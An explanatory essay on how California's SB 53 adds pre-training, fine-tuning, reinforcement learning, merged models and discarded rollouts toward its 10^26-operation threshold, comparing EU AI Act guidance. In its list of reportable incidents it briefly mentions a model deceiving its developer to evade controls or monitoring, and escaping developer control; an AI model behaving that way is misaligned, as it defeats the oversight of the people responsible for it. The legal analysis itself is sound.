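# How California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications toward its compute threshold

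## What SB 53 regulates and how a modern model is trained

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that regulates the most heavily trained artificial intelligence models and their developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Most of it took effect on January 1, 2026, and some provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Developers must publish information about their models and report serious incidents to the state, but they don't need a license, or state approval to release a model. The law applies to a company if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), so whether a company is covered depends on which parts of a model's training are counted.

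SB 53 is the smaller successor of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down completely and to undergo yearly outside audits, with penalties tied to the cost of the computing. The Legislature dropped all of these provisions, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts in *California's SB 53*, leaving mainly a disclosure law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that because developers hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies some power to check. New York amended its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in March 2026 and adopted California's definition of a frontier model, according to the Center for Data Innovation. An ambiguity in California's definition may therefore also exist in New York's.

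### Who falls under the law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added section 22757.11, which contains the law's definitions, to the Business and Professions Code. Subdivision (f) defines a foundation model as an AI model "trained on a broad data set", designed to produce general output, and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A model that drafts letters, writes software and summarizes contracts meets this definition, but a program that only plays chess does not, however much computing went into it.

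Subdivision (i)(1) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Under the counting rule in subdivision (i)(2), that quantity includes the operations of the first training run and of "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

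Subdivision (h) defines a frontier developer as a person (in law this includes a company) who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Because the definition covers intended use, a company that starts a training run and plans to take it past 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from the start of the run.

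These definitions use the number of computing operations as a rough proxy for a model's capability, rather than measuring capability directly. Curl (2025) explains in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that the proxy rests on scaling laws, the finding that models trained with more computing tend to be more capable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and the Carnegie Endowment expected other major labs to exceed it soon.

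### Duties and penalties

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A developer can meet this requirement by publishing the information in a system card, the technical document that often accompanies a release. The requirement also applies to "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. The counting rule uses a different phrase, "material modifications."

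Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The California Legislature listed four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
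- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model providing expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

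The law also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and from retaliating when employees who handle safety incidents report serious dangers or violations.

SB 53 places heavier duties on large frontier developers, meaning those whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover, among other things, the capability levels the company treats as dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its models inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any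 material change. Its transparency reports must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The Act's civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The Future of Privacy Forum describes both the risk summaries and the penalties as if they applied to all frontier developers, but the statute limits them to large ones. A start-up with modest revenue that crosses 10^26 operations must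 publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under the Act if it fails to do so. Its employees can still sue over retaliation.

### Operations and the size of 10^26

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Integer operations use whole numbers. Floating-point operations, usually abbreviated FLOP, use a format similar to scientific notation that can represent both very large and very small values. SB 53 counts both kinds of operation the same way. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares computing to using an abacus, where the amount of compute is roughly the number of times the beads move.

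Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with hardware speed, which engineers measure in operations per second (FLOPS). A slow cluster of chips that runs for a year can perform the same number of operations as a fast one that runs for a week, and SB 53 treats the two alike.

The totals grow so large because of how neural networks work. Most of their computation consists of multiplying and summing large grids of numbers, as the chip maker NVIDIA explains in its description of Blackwell Ultra, a chip for AI data centers. One such chip can perform at most 5 × 10^15 operations a second on numbers stored in 8 bits. Real training runs fall short of the peak, partly because chips sit idle while data moves between them. Suppose that a developer has 100,000 of these chips and gets 40% of their peak speed:

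100,000 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^20 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^20) = 500,000 seconds, or about 5.8 days

A single chip at the same utilization would need nearly 1,600 years. With 100,000 of NVIDIA's earlier Hopper chips, which peak at 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, the job would take about two weeks. Blackwell Ultra is also three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, and a developer able to do all its training with 4-bit numbers could reach 10^26 operations in about two days. The statute does not adjust for precision, so multiplying two 4-bit numbers adds as much to the total as multiplying two 32-bit numbers. Because the threshold is fixed, developers can reach it faster with each generation of chips. The European Union's AI Act sets its corresponding threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

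### How developers train a current model

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's output is meaningless at first. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights in several stages.

Pre-training comes first and usually lasts longest. The developer collects an enormous body of text, often along with computer code and images, and cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a passage and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training software works out how a small change in each weight would have made the actual next token more likely, and adjusts the weights accordingly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. To predict well, a model has to pick up grammar, facts, programming languages and some reasoning. The resulting model can continue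 almost any document but is an unreliable assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Many developers then train the model on the same prediction task with different data, a stage called continued pre-training. They may want the model to know more about medicine or software, handle a language that was rare in the original data, work with very long documents, or learn about recent events. The counting rule does not mention continued pre-training by name.

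In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of the behavior it wants, typically a request paired with a good answer. People write some of these answers, and other models generate many of them. The model again learns by predicting tokens, but usually only those in the answer, so it learns to respond to a request instead of just continuing the text. The datasets are tiny compared with the pre-training data, and this stage normally takes a small share of the training operations.

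In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task, without an answer to copy. The developer gives the model a task, and the model usually generates several attempts, known as rollouts. Automatic tests may score the attempts at a programming problem, and a comparison with the known solution may score those at a mathematics problem. For a request with no single right answer, the scorer may be a second model trained to imitate human judgments. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If a model writes 16 programs for a problem and three pass the tests, the adjustment favors whatever those three had in common.

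The attempts take a great deal of computing. A model writes each attempt, or rollout, token by token, and on a hard problem it may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. For example, a single pass through 100,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt, would require the model to generate 32 billion tokens before any scoring or any change to the weights. An attempt can be far longer when the task is to operate a computer for hours.

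Developers continue to train a model after release, using fine-tuning and more RL to correct faults or add abilities, and publish the result under a new version number. They may also build a different product from the same pre-trained model, so one pre-training run can be the basis for a family of models. The stages do not always come in the order given here, and a developer can alternate between fine-tuning and RL several times.

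A rule that counted only pre-training would leave out the later stages of training, which give current models much of their skill at mathematics, programming and long tasks. A developer could also shift work into those stages without getting closer to the threshold.

### What the text leaves open

The counting rule avoids that gap by including the later stages, but the California Legislature did not specify which operations within a stage belong in the total. This hardly matters for pre-training, because nearly all the computing goes into adjusting the weights. In RL, the model also generates attempts, other software or other models score them, and the developer may throw many of them away. The total for the same training run could vary widely depending on how much of this additional computing counts.

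The counting rule covers fine-tuning and RL by name, and other changes count if they are material. SB 53 doesn't define "material" either, and it sets no percentage, number of operations or gain in ability above which a change qualifies.

It is also unclear whose changes count. The rule refers to "the developer" and "a preceding foundation model", and many companies build on models that somebody else trained. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. If Airbnb fine-tunes Qwen for customer service, it might have to add the small amount of compute it used to the amount Alibaba used before, which Alibaba has not disclosed.

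## How the statute adds up the stages of training

Under SB 53, a developer adds the operations used in a model's first training run to those used in each later stage of training that went into the model. The statute states this rule in a single sentence, and lawyers could dispute almost every phrase of it.

### The phrases of the counting rule

The rule lists what the quantity of computing power "shall include". "Shall" means a developer must count the listed items, so it cannot leave out its reinforcement learning (RL) by arguing that it was only a finishing touch. "Include" is less clear because it could introduce either a complete list, in which case nothing else counts, or a minimum, to which a court could add other kinds of computing.

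Wording elsewhere in the Act gives some support to reading the counting rule's list as complete. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a web page with the bill's successive versions, has the longer phrase "shall include, but not be limited to" in the provisions on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. In July 2025 the chapter on frontier AI also contained "including, but not limited to", in a passage on safety incidents that the Legislature later deleted. Because the drafters used such phrases elsewhere but not in the counting rule, they may have meant its list to be complete.

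The list still reads more naturally as a minimum. The Legislature defined a frontier model with "means", the usual word for a full definition, then switched to "include" in the very next paragraph. Section 5 also requires courts to construe the Act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". On either reading, the computing a company uses to answer its customers' questions does not count, because the total covers only computing with which a model "was trained".

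The Legislature did not define "the original training run". The phrase ordinarily means the run that starts from random weights, which for a language model is pre-training. Continued pre-training, which the statute's list does not name, could be part of the original run because the training task is the same, or it could be fine-tuning because the developer is training an existing model further on selected data. Its operations count toward the total either way. To exclude them, a developer would have to argue that continued pre-training is neither of these, that it is not a material modification, and that the list is complete.

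The words "any subsequent" set no minimum size or time limit for fine-tuning or RL. Releasing a model or giving it a new version number does not stop the count. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, then issues an update every few months, each trained from the latest weights with another 10^25 operations. After three updates the total is exactly 10^26, which is not yet "greater than" the threshold. The fourth update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, making that version a frontier model even though no single stage reached 10^26.

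The Legislature wrote "a preceding foundation model", which fits any earlier model in the chain, rather than "the immediately preceding" one. That wording supports counting the first two updates in the total for the fourth. The developer might argue that only the third update precedes the fourth. But if only the latest stage counted, the total in this example would stay at 8 × 10^25 however many updates the developer issued, and "any subsequent" would mean very little.

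The later training must also be something the developer "applies to" a preceding model, which in practice means that it starts from that model's weights and changes them. A developer that only borrows ideas from an older model does not meet this requirement. Whether it matters who trained the preceding model is a separate dispute.

### The sum and its branches

Read this way, the rule gives the following total for a model with n later stages of training:

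C(model) = C(original run) + C(stage 1) + C(stage 2) + … + C(stage n)

C stands for the number of operations. The stages are the sequence that led to the finished model, in which each stage after the first began from the weights the previous one produced.

The sum is easy when a developer works on one model at a time. It is less clear when several products share one pre-trained model. Suppose a company does a base run of 6 × 10^25 operations, continues pre-training for another 2 × 10^25, and then copies the resulting model. One copy goes through heavy RL and becomes product A, and the other gets lighter further training and becomes product B.

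| Stage | Operations | In A's line of descent? | In B's line of descent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Continued pre-training | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| RL for A | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Further training for B | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Total | 1.25 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^25 |

If each model has its own total, only A is a frontier model. If the company has to pool the branches, the total is 1.25 × 10^26 operations and both are frontier models. The result can also depend on how a single stage is classified. If the continued pre-training did not count, A would have only 9 × 10^25 operations and would fall below the threshold.

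One argument for pooling rests on the rule's literal wording, which counts "any" subsequent RL that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The company applied A's RL to the model from which B also descends, so on a strict reading those operations count toward B's total as well.

The argument for pooling fails because the counting rule only explains the quantity in the paragraph before it, which is the computing power used to train one particular model. A's reinforcement learning did not change any of B's weights, so it was not used to train B. The definition of a frontier developer also uses the singular. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, it refers to the computing power a person has used or intends to use "to train the frontier model". Pooling would also have an odd result, because B could become a frontier model months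 after the company finished it if the company gave A more training.

The bill's history also indicates that legislators expected a company could have some models above the threshold and others below it. The July 2025 version would have placed duties on a large developer for its foundation models generally, though the developer could exclude those it considered incapable of posing material catastrophic risks. The September amendments limited most of the duties to frontier models. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists "Excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the ways the bill had become narrower.

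A alone makes the company in the example a frontier developer, so the choice between the two readings affects only B. The company must publish a transparency report for A but need not publish one for B. The law encourages but does not require it to report critical safety incidents involving B. The whistleblower provisions, however, cover both models, because in the Labor Code the Legislature defined catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model of a frontier developer. An employee responsible for safety incidents who discloses a serious danger from B therefore has the same protection as one who discloses a danger from A.

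Pooling would matter far more to a company that has no model above the threshold. Suppose the company builds ten products on the shared model and gives each 1.9 × 10^25 operations of its own. The company has used 2.7 × 10^26 operations in total, but each product has only 9.9 × 10^25, so the company is not a frontier developer. This result fits the threshold's role as a proxy for what a model can do, because none of the ten has received all of that training. A single model given the same ten courses of training in sequence would have the full 2.7 × 10^26.

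A's status also changes during training. The shared model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, so A passes the threshold two-thirds of the way through its RL. If the company publishes the shared model's weights, it is not releasing a frontier model. But because intended computing counts, the company was a frontier developer from the start of the base run if it had planned all of A's training from the beginning, and became one later if it decided on the extra RL only after seeing the finished base model.

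### Failed runs, trial runs and merged models

The Legislature did not say whether to count the compute from a training run that a developer abandons. Suppose a run goes wrong after 4 × 10^25 operations, and the developer discards the weights, corrects the fault and trains a new model from random weights with 7 × 10^25. The engineers may have learned a great deal from the failed run, but it contributed nothing to the finished model's weights. The most natural reading of "the original training run" is the run that produced those weights, which makes the total 7 × 10^25. A court that read the Act liberally might say that the company used 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train this model. That reading would measure the whole project rather than the model, and it is hard to reconcile with the words "was trained".

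A partial failure is harder to count. During a long run, developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. If training becomes unstable or a machine fails, they go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat some of the work. Suppose a developer keeps steps totaling 9.5 × 10^25 operations and discards steps totaling 10^25. The discarded steps had no effect on the finished model, which suggests a total of 9.5 × 10^25. But the rule covers computing "for" the original training run, and the discarded steps were part of that run in the ordinary sense. Counting them gives 1.05 × 10^26. A developer that calculates the total from how long its chips were busy will normally include the discarded steps, whereas one that uses the size of the model and the amount of text in the final sequence of steps will leave them out. SB 53 does not prescribe either method.

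A developer that sets out to train a model with more than 10^26 operations but gives up at 3 × 10^25 is a frontier developer for as long as it intends to pass the threshold. Once it abandons the plan, it has neither trained a frontier model nor intends to, so it probably ceases to be a frontier developer, although the phrase "initiated the training of" in the definition leaves some room for argument. If the developer later builds a new model on the abandoned weights, the 3 × 10^25 operations count in full toward the new model's total.

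Compute used for small trial runs doesn't count toward the threshold. Before a large run, developers usually train many small models to choose settings and compare mixtures of data, but they don't carry over the weights. These trials aren't part of the original run, and they aren't "subsequent" because they come before it. Whether they count would be open to argument only if the developer used a trial model's weights as the starting point for the large model.

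Merging creates the opposite problem, because a merged model has more than one parent. Developers can combine models that share an ancestor by averaging their weights. Suppose the company in the example makes two specialist versions of its shared model, one for programming and one for mathematics, and spends 1.5 × 10^25 operations on each. Each has a total of 9.5 × 10^25. The company then averages them:

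8 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

Both courses of training shaped the merged weights, so both belong in the sum. The shared 8 × 10^25 operations count once because the company performed them once. Averaging the weights takes almost no computing, roughly 2 × 10^12 operations for models with a trillion weights each, so a company could turn two models below the threshold into a frontier model within minutes.

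The rule does not fit a merged model well, because it refers to "a" preceding foundation model and "the" original training run. But California's codes generally treat a singular noun as covering the plural, so a court would probably not decide the matter on the singular wording. Nothing in the definition suggests counting only the parent with the larger total, as a developer might propose. That would leave the merged model at 9.5 × 10^25 and ignore the other parent's training, which also affected the merged weights.

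Finally, a developer may train a new model from random weights but reuse the data, code and settings of an older one. The count then starts again at zero because the developer has not modified the old model, even if the new one behaves much like it and carries the next version number. Using the old model to generate training data for the new one raises a further question about which operations count as training. If the developer instead copies the old weights into a larger network and trains that, the old model's operations remain in the total because the larger model descends from it, even if the name changes.

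Adding up the stages gives companies some legal advantage in training a new model from scratch instead of modifying an existing one. A company with a model trained on 9 × 10^25 operations would pass the 10^26 threshold if it used another 2 × 10^25 to modify that model, but would stay below it if it trained a replacement with 9 × 10^25. The company would have to pay for more than four times as much computing to train the replacement as to modify the existing model, so few companies are likely to choose this merely to avoid the Act.

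### How the sentence entered the bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025. At first the bill contained only a statement that the Legislature intended to pass safeguards for frontier models. By spring it covered CalCompute and whistleblower protections. The Senate passed that version 37–0 on May 28, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

The bill took on its present subject on July 8, when amendments added the chapter on transparency. In a press release the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener called the bill "a work in progress" and said the new provisions drew on the recommendations of a working group that Governor Newsom had convened.

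These amendments almost certainly added the counting rule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, includes the text with the committee's changes marked. The committee changed a cross-reference in the counting rule, and the comparison on the CalMatters page shows a new label replacing the old one, "(B)". The rule must therefore have been in the bill before the committee edited it, and the chapter that contains it was only eight days old.

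At that time the rule was part of the definition of a "large developer", a person who had trained "at least one foundation model" with more than 10^26 operations. The Attorney General was to replace the whole definition by regulation from January 1, 2027, and the statutory text would continue only if the Attorney General had not adopted a regulation by then. The drafters may have left so much unspecified because the text was meant to be temporary, though no document confirms this.

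In July, a committee added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, and removed a legislative finding that a threshold of 10^26 "captures the current frontier of foundation model development". Later amendments raised the revenue figure to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Neither set of amendments changed what the counting rule covers.

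The amendments of September 5 moved the rule into a new definition of "frontier model", so that it now determines which models SB 53 covers as well as which companies. They also took away the Attorney General's power to redefine the scope and gave the Department of Technology the task of recommending changes to the Legislature, which made a temporary definition a lasting one. The wording of the rule changed in two places. The July version covered computing for the original training run and any subsequent "material modifications to a preceding foundation model". The September version adds a second "for" before "any subsequent", which makes it clearer that the computing for the later stages counts. It also adds "the developer applies" before "to a preceding foundation model", and those words are the source of the dispute over changes made by other companies. The Assembly passed the bill on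 September 12, by 45 votes to 7.

The published analyses do not explain the counting rule. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the July 8 definition without mentioning the rule, and its discussion of scope concerned the size of the threshold and the new revenue condition. It also wrongly described large developers as those "with access to" 10^26 floating-point operations per second, which is a speed, whereas the threshold is a total number of operations. In September the committee restated the definition of a frontier model, again without the rule, and did not list the three added words among the significant changes.

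The Office of Senate Floor Analyses gave the 10^26 figure but did not discuss how later training counts toward it. Its analysis also repeated a statement from Wiener's office that the Attorney General could adjust the bill's scope, a power the September amendments had just removed. The legislative record appears to contain nothing on what the counting rule means, so a court would have to rely on the words of the Act, the changes between versions and the general purposes in its findings. In one finding, the Legislature calls for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which either side in a dispute about the total could quote.

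### What the governor's working group said about thresholds

The July amendments drew on the working group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on June 17, 2025. The report discusses thresholds at some length but does not say whether fine-tuning or RL belongs in a total of training compute. It also does not endorse any bill.

Bommasani and colleagues described four kinds of threshold. Lawmakers can use properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the cost of a model, including its training compute; the model's performance in tests; or its impact, such as its number of commercial users. They advised lawmakers to choose according to the law's purpose, and to consider how early a developer can know the relevant figure, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. They also warned that implementation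 may stall if people disagree about how to determine the figure. The uncertainty over how to count repeated steps and merged models could lead to such a disagreement.

Training compute did fairly well on these tests. According to the report, there are fairly authoritative methods for measuring it, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it. But the report also notes that models for different kinds of data use very different amounts of compute, that more efficient algorithms may force frequent changes to a threshold, and that total compute is a weak guide to risk because it does not reflect how people distribute and use a model.

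Two further objections concern computing outside the traditional training run. The first is that computing is increasingly shifting from training to inference, the running of a finished model. A model that "thinks" for longer before answering can solve harder problems, but the extra operations take place while it is in use, so they would not add to SB 53's total. The second is that developers would need "complex accounting" for synthetic data and for distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another. The working group did not propose a method for this accounting, and the Legislature did not adopt one three months later.

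Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an inexpensive first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look. A footnote adds that rules may need to treat a company that modifies a model differently from the one that first trained it, and that lawmakers have to account for derivative models and more continual development if obligations are to stay in proportion to risk. This footnote is the closest the report comes to addressing how to add up training stages, but it concerns which companies should bear which duties and doesn't explain how to calculate the total.

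The July committee quoted the passage about a first filter and responded with the revenue condition, taking the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal by the AI company Anthropic. This followed one piece of the working group's advice but went against another. The group's report had called generic thresholds based on properties of the developer, such as revenue, generally undesirable because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, and it gave DeepSeek as an example. In the final Act, whether a company is covered at all no longer depends on revenue, only on training compute.

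## Which operations of reinforcement learning belong in the count

To calculate a model's total training compute, a developer must add up the operations used in each stage. Developers and regulators broadly agree on how to estimate the operations used in pre-training. For reinforcement learning (RL), they first have to settle which operations count as computing "for" that stage, and this choice can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold.

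### Estimating the operations of pre-training

The standard estimate is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Many current models send each token through only part of the network, so N counts only the active parameters, which may be a small fraction of the total.

The 6 is the number of operations per active weight when the model trains on one token. In the forward pass, the model computes a prediction from the text, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, for 2 operations. In the backward pass, the training software works back through the network from the error in the prediction. At each layer, it computes how the error depends on the weights, so that it can adjust them, and on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before.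 Each of these two calculations takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 operations. Adjusting the weights adds very little, because the software does it only once for a batch of perhaps millions of tokens.

The figure is lower when a developer freezes some of the weights during fine-tuning. The software can then skip one of the two backward calculations for the frozen weights, so each needs about 4 operations per token, as Erben, Negele and colleagues explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

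The formula leaves out some arithmetic, mainly in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation the longer the text is. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 operations from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. They recommend the simple formula for most purposes, but a more detailed one if developers start training mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. Some RL attempts are that long, so the formula probably undercounts RL by more than it undercounts pre-training.

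### The parts of a reinforcement learning step

Generating rollouts takes one forward pass per token, or about 2 operations per active parameter. It requires no backward pass because the model isn't learning yet.

Scoring the rollouts with a test program takes very little arithmetic. A reward model, a neural network that judges answers, processes every token at about 2 operations for each of its own parameters. Many developers also run a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before RL, on the same rollouts. It computes how likely it would have been to write the same text, and the training software uses the result to limit how far the new model drifts from it. The software then updates the new model's weights on the rollouts, at about 6 operations per parameter per token, as in pre-training.

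Generating a token therefore takes about a third as much compute as training on it. But developers often generate far more tokens than they train on. They may keep only the best attempts, or drop a problem if all attempts at it succeeded or all failed, since the model then has nothing to learn from comparing them.

Suppose a model has 4 × 10^11 active parameters, and its developer pre-trains it on 3 × 10^13 tokens. In the RL stage, the model generates 4 × 10^13 tokens of rollouts. The developer discards three quarters of them and updates the weights on the remaining 10^13 tokens. The reward model has 10^11 parameters and processes all the rollouts. The reference model is as large as the main model and processes only the ones the developer keeps.

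| Part of training | Calculation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| RL updates | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Generating the kept rollouts | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 0.8 × 10^25 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
| Generating the discarded rollouts | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.28 × 10^26 |
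| Running the reference model | 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 | 0.8 × 10^25 | 1.36 × 10^26 |
| Running the reward model | 2 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^13) | 0.8 × 10^25 | 1.44 × 10^26 |

If only the updates count, the total is 9.6 × 10^25 operations and the model is below the threshold. Also counting the generation of the kept rollouts puts the total over the threshold and makes the model a frontier model. Generating all the rollouts, including the discarded ones, takes 3.2 × 10^25 operations, more than the updates take.

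The imbalance can be much greater. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, searched through possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training updates would leave out more than 99% of the computing. AlphaGo Zero isn't a foundation model, since it only plays Go, but a developer could have a language model search through possible answers in a similar way.

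### Whether generating rollouts counts

A developer that wants to leave generation out of the count can cite the definition of a frontier model, which refers to the computing with which a model "was trained". A model generates an attempt the same way it generates a response for a customer, without any change to its weights. The counting rule also groups fine-tuning and RL with "other material modifications", which suggests that RL counts because it modifies the model, and only the weight updates do that. This reading is easier to apply in advance, because a developer can plan how many tokens to train on but may not know how many attempts it will discard.

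The main difficulty with this argument is that the Legislature counted computing "for" reinforcement learning, when it could have counted only the operations that change the weights. Reinforcement learning consists of making attempts and learning from their scores, so it can't happen without the attempts. The developer has the model write them for training, unlike its answers to customers. Nobody proposes to leave out the forward pass in pre-training, which doesn't change any weights either.

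Discarded rollouts are a harder case because the model never trains on these attempts. Still, the developer has to generate and score them to find out which are worth keeping. A discarded attempt may also affect the update indirectly, if the software compares the successful attempts with the average score for the whole group. The case for counting is weakest when a machine failure destroys an attempt before the developer scores it.

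Erben and colleagues propose a test for the European Union's AI Act that helps decide which operations to count. They would count computing if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Rollouts meet the second condition because attempts by one version of a model lose much of their value for training a different model. The study is less clear about discarded rollouts. Its annex would let developers leave out operations whose outputs are never used to calculate an update, which seems to include discarded rollouts.

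The wording of SB 53 supports counting all the compute used to generate rollouts more strongly than it supports counting none of it. A court might instead count only the compute for rollouts on which the model trained. In the example, that would still put the model above the threshold.

### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission has dealt with the same problem in more detail. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is as capable as the most advanced models, and so may pose systemic risk, if the "cumulative" computing used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations. According to recital 111 in the Act's preamble, this total includes computing used for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

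In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the general rule is that developers should account for all computing that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission added examples of what to include and what a developer may leave out:

| Computing | Included in the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly contributes to updating the weights | Yes |
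| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behavior) that serve only as diagnosis | No |
| Research that helps only through the lessons people draw from it | No |
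| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

The European Commission's reasoning on synthetic data fits rollouts well, although it did not mention them by name, because they contribute to a model's capabilities and are normally private data that a model has generated. Under that reasoning, if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The model in the example would then have a total of at least 1.28 × 10^26 operations.

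For models without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower measure that counts only the computing that directly contributes to updating the weights. It is mainly used to help decide whether a model is a general-purpose model, for which the indicative threshold is 10^23 operations. The two measures resemble the two main readings of SB 53. The phrase "computing for" RL seems closer to the broad measure, though the California Legislature did not adopt the wording of either.

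The guidelines are not binding even in Europe. The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its own enforcement on the guidelines. It has reserved the right to change its list of exclusions as technology develops, but its website showed no revised version in May 2026. A July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates the guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake, and describes no change in how to count. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the 10^25 threshold itself, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

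AI companies have published less on the subject. In its brief *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, recommends leaving out versions and branches of a model that the developer discards, because information from them isn't explicitly included in the final model. The brief does not mention rollouts, reward models, synthetic data or teacher models. A developer might compare a discarded rollout to a discarded branch, but the Forum was writing about experimental versions of a model, and a discarded rollout is part of the process that produced the final version.

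Europe's threshold and the Forum's 2024 brief both come from a period when these questions mattered less. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

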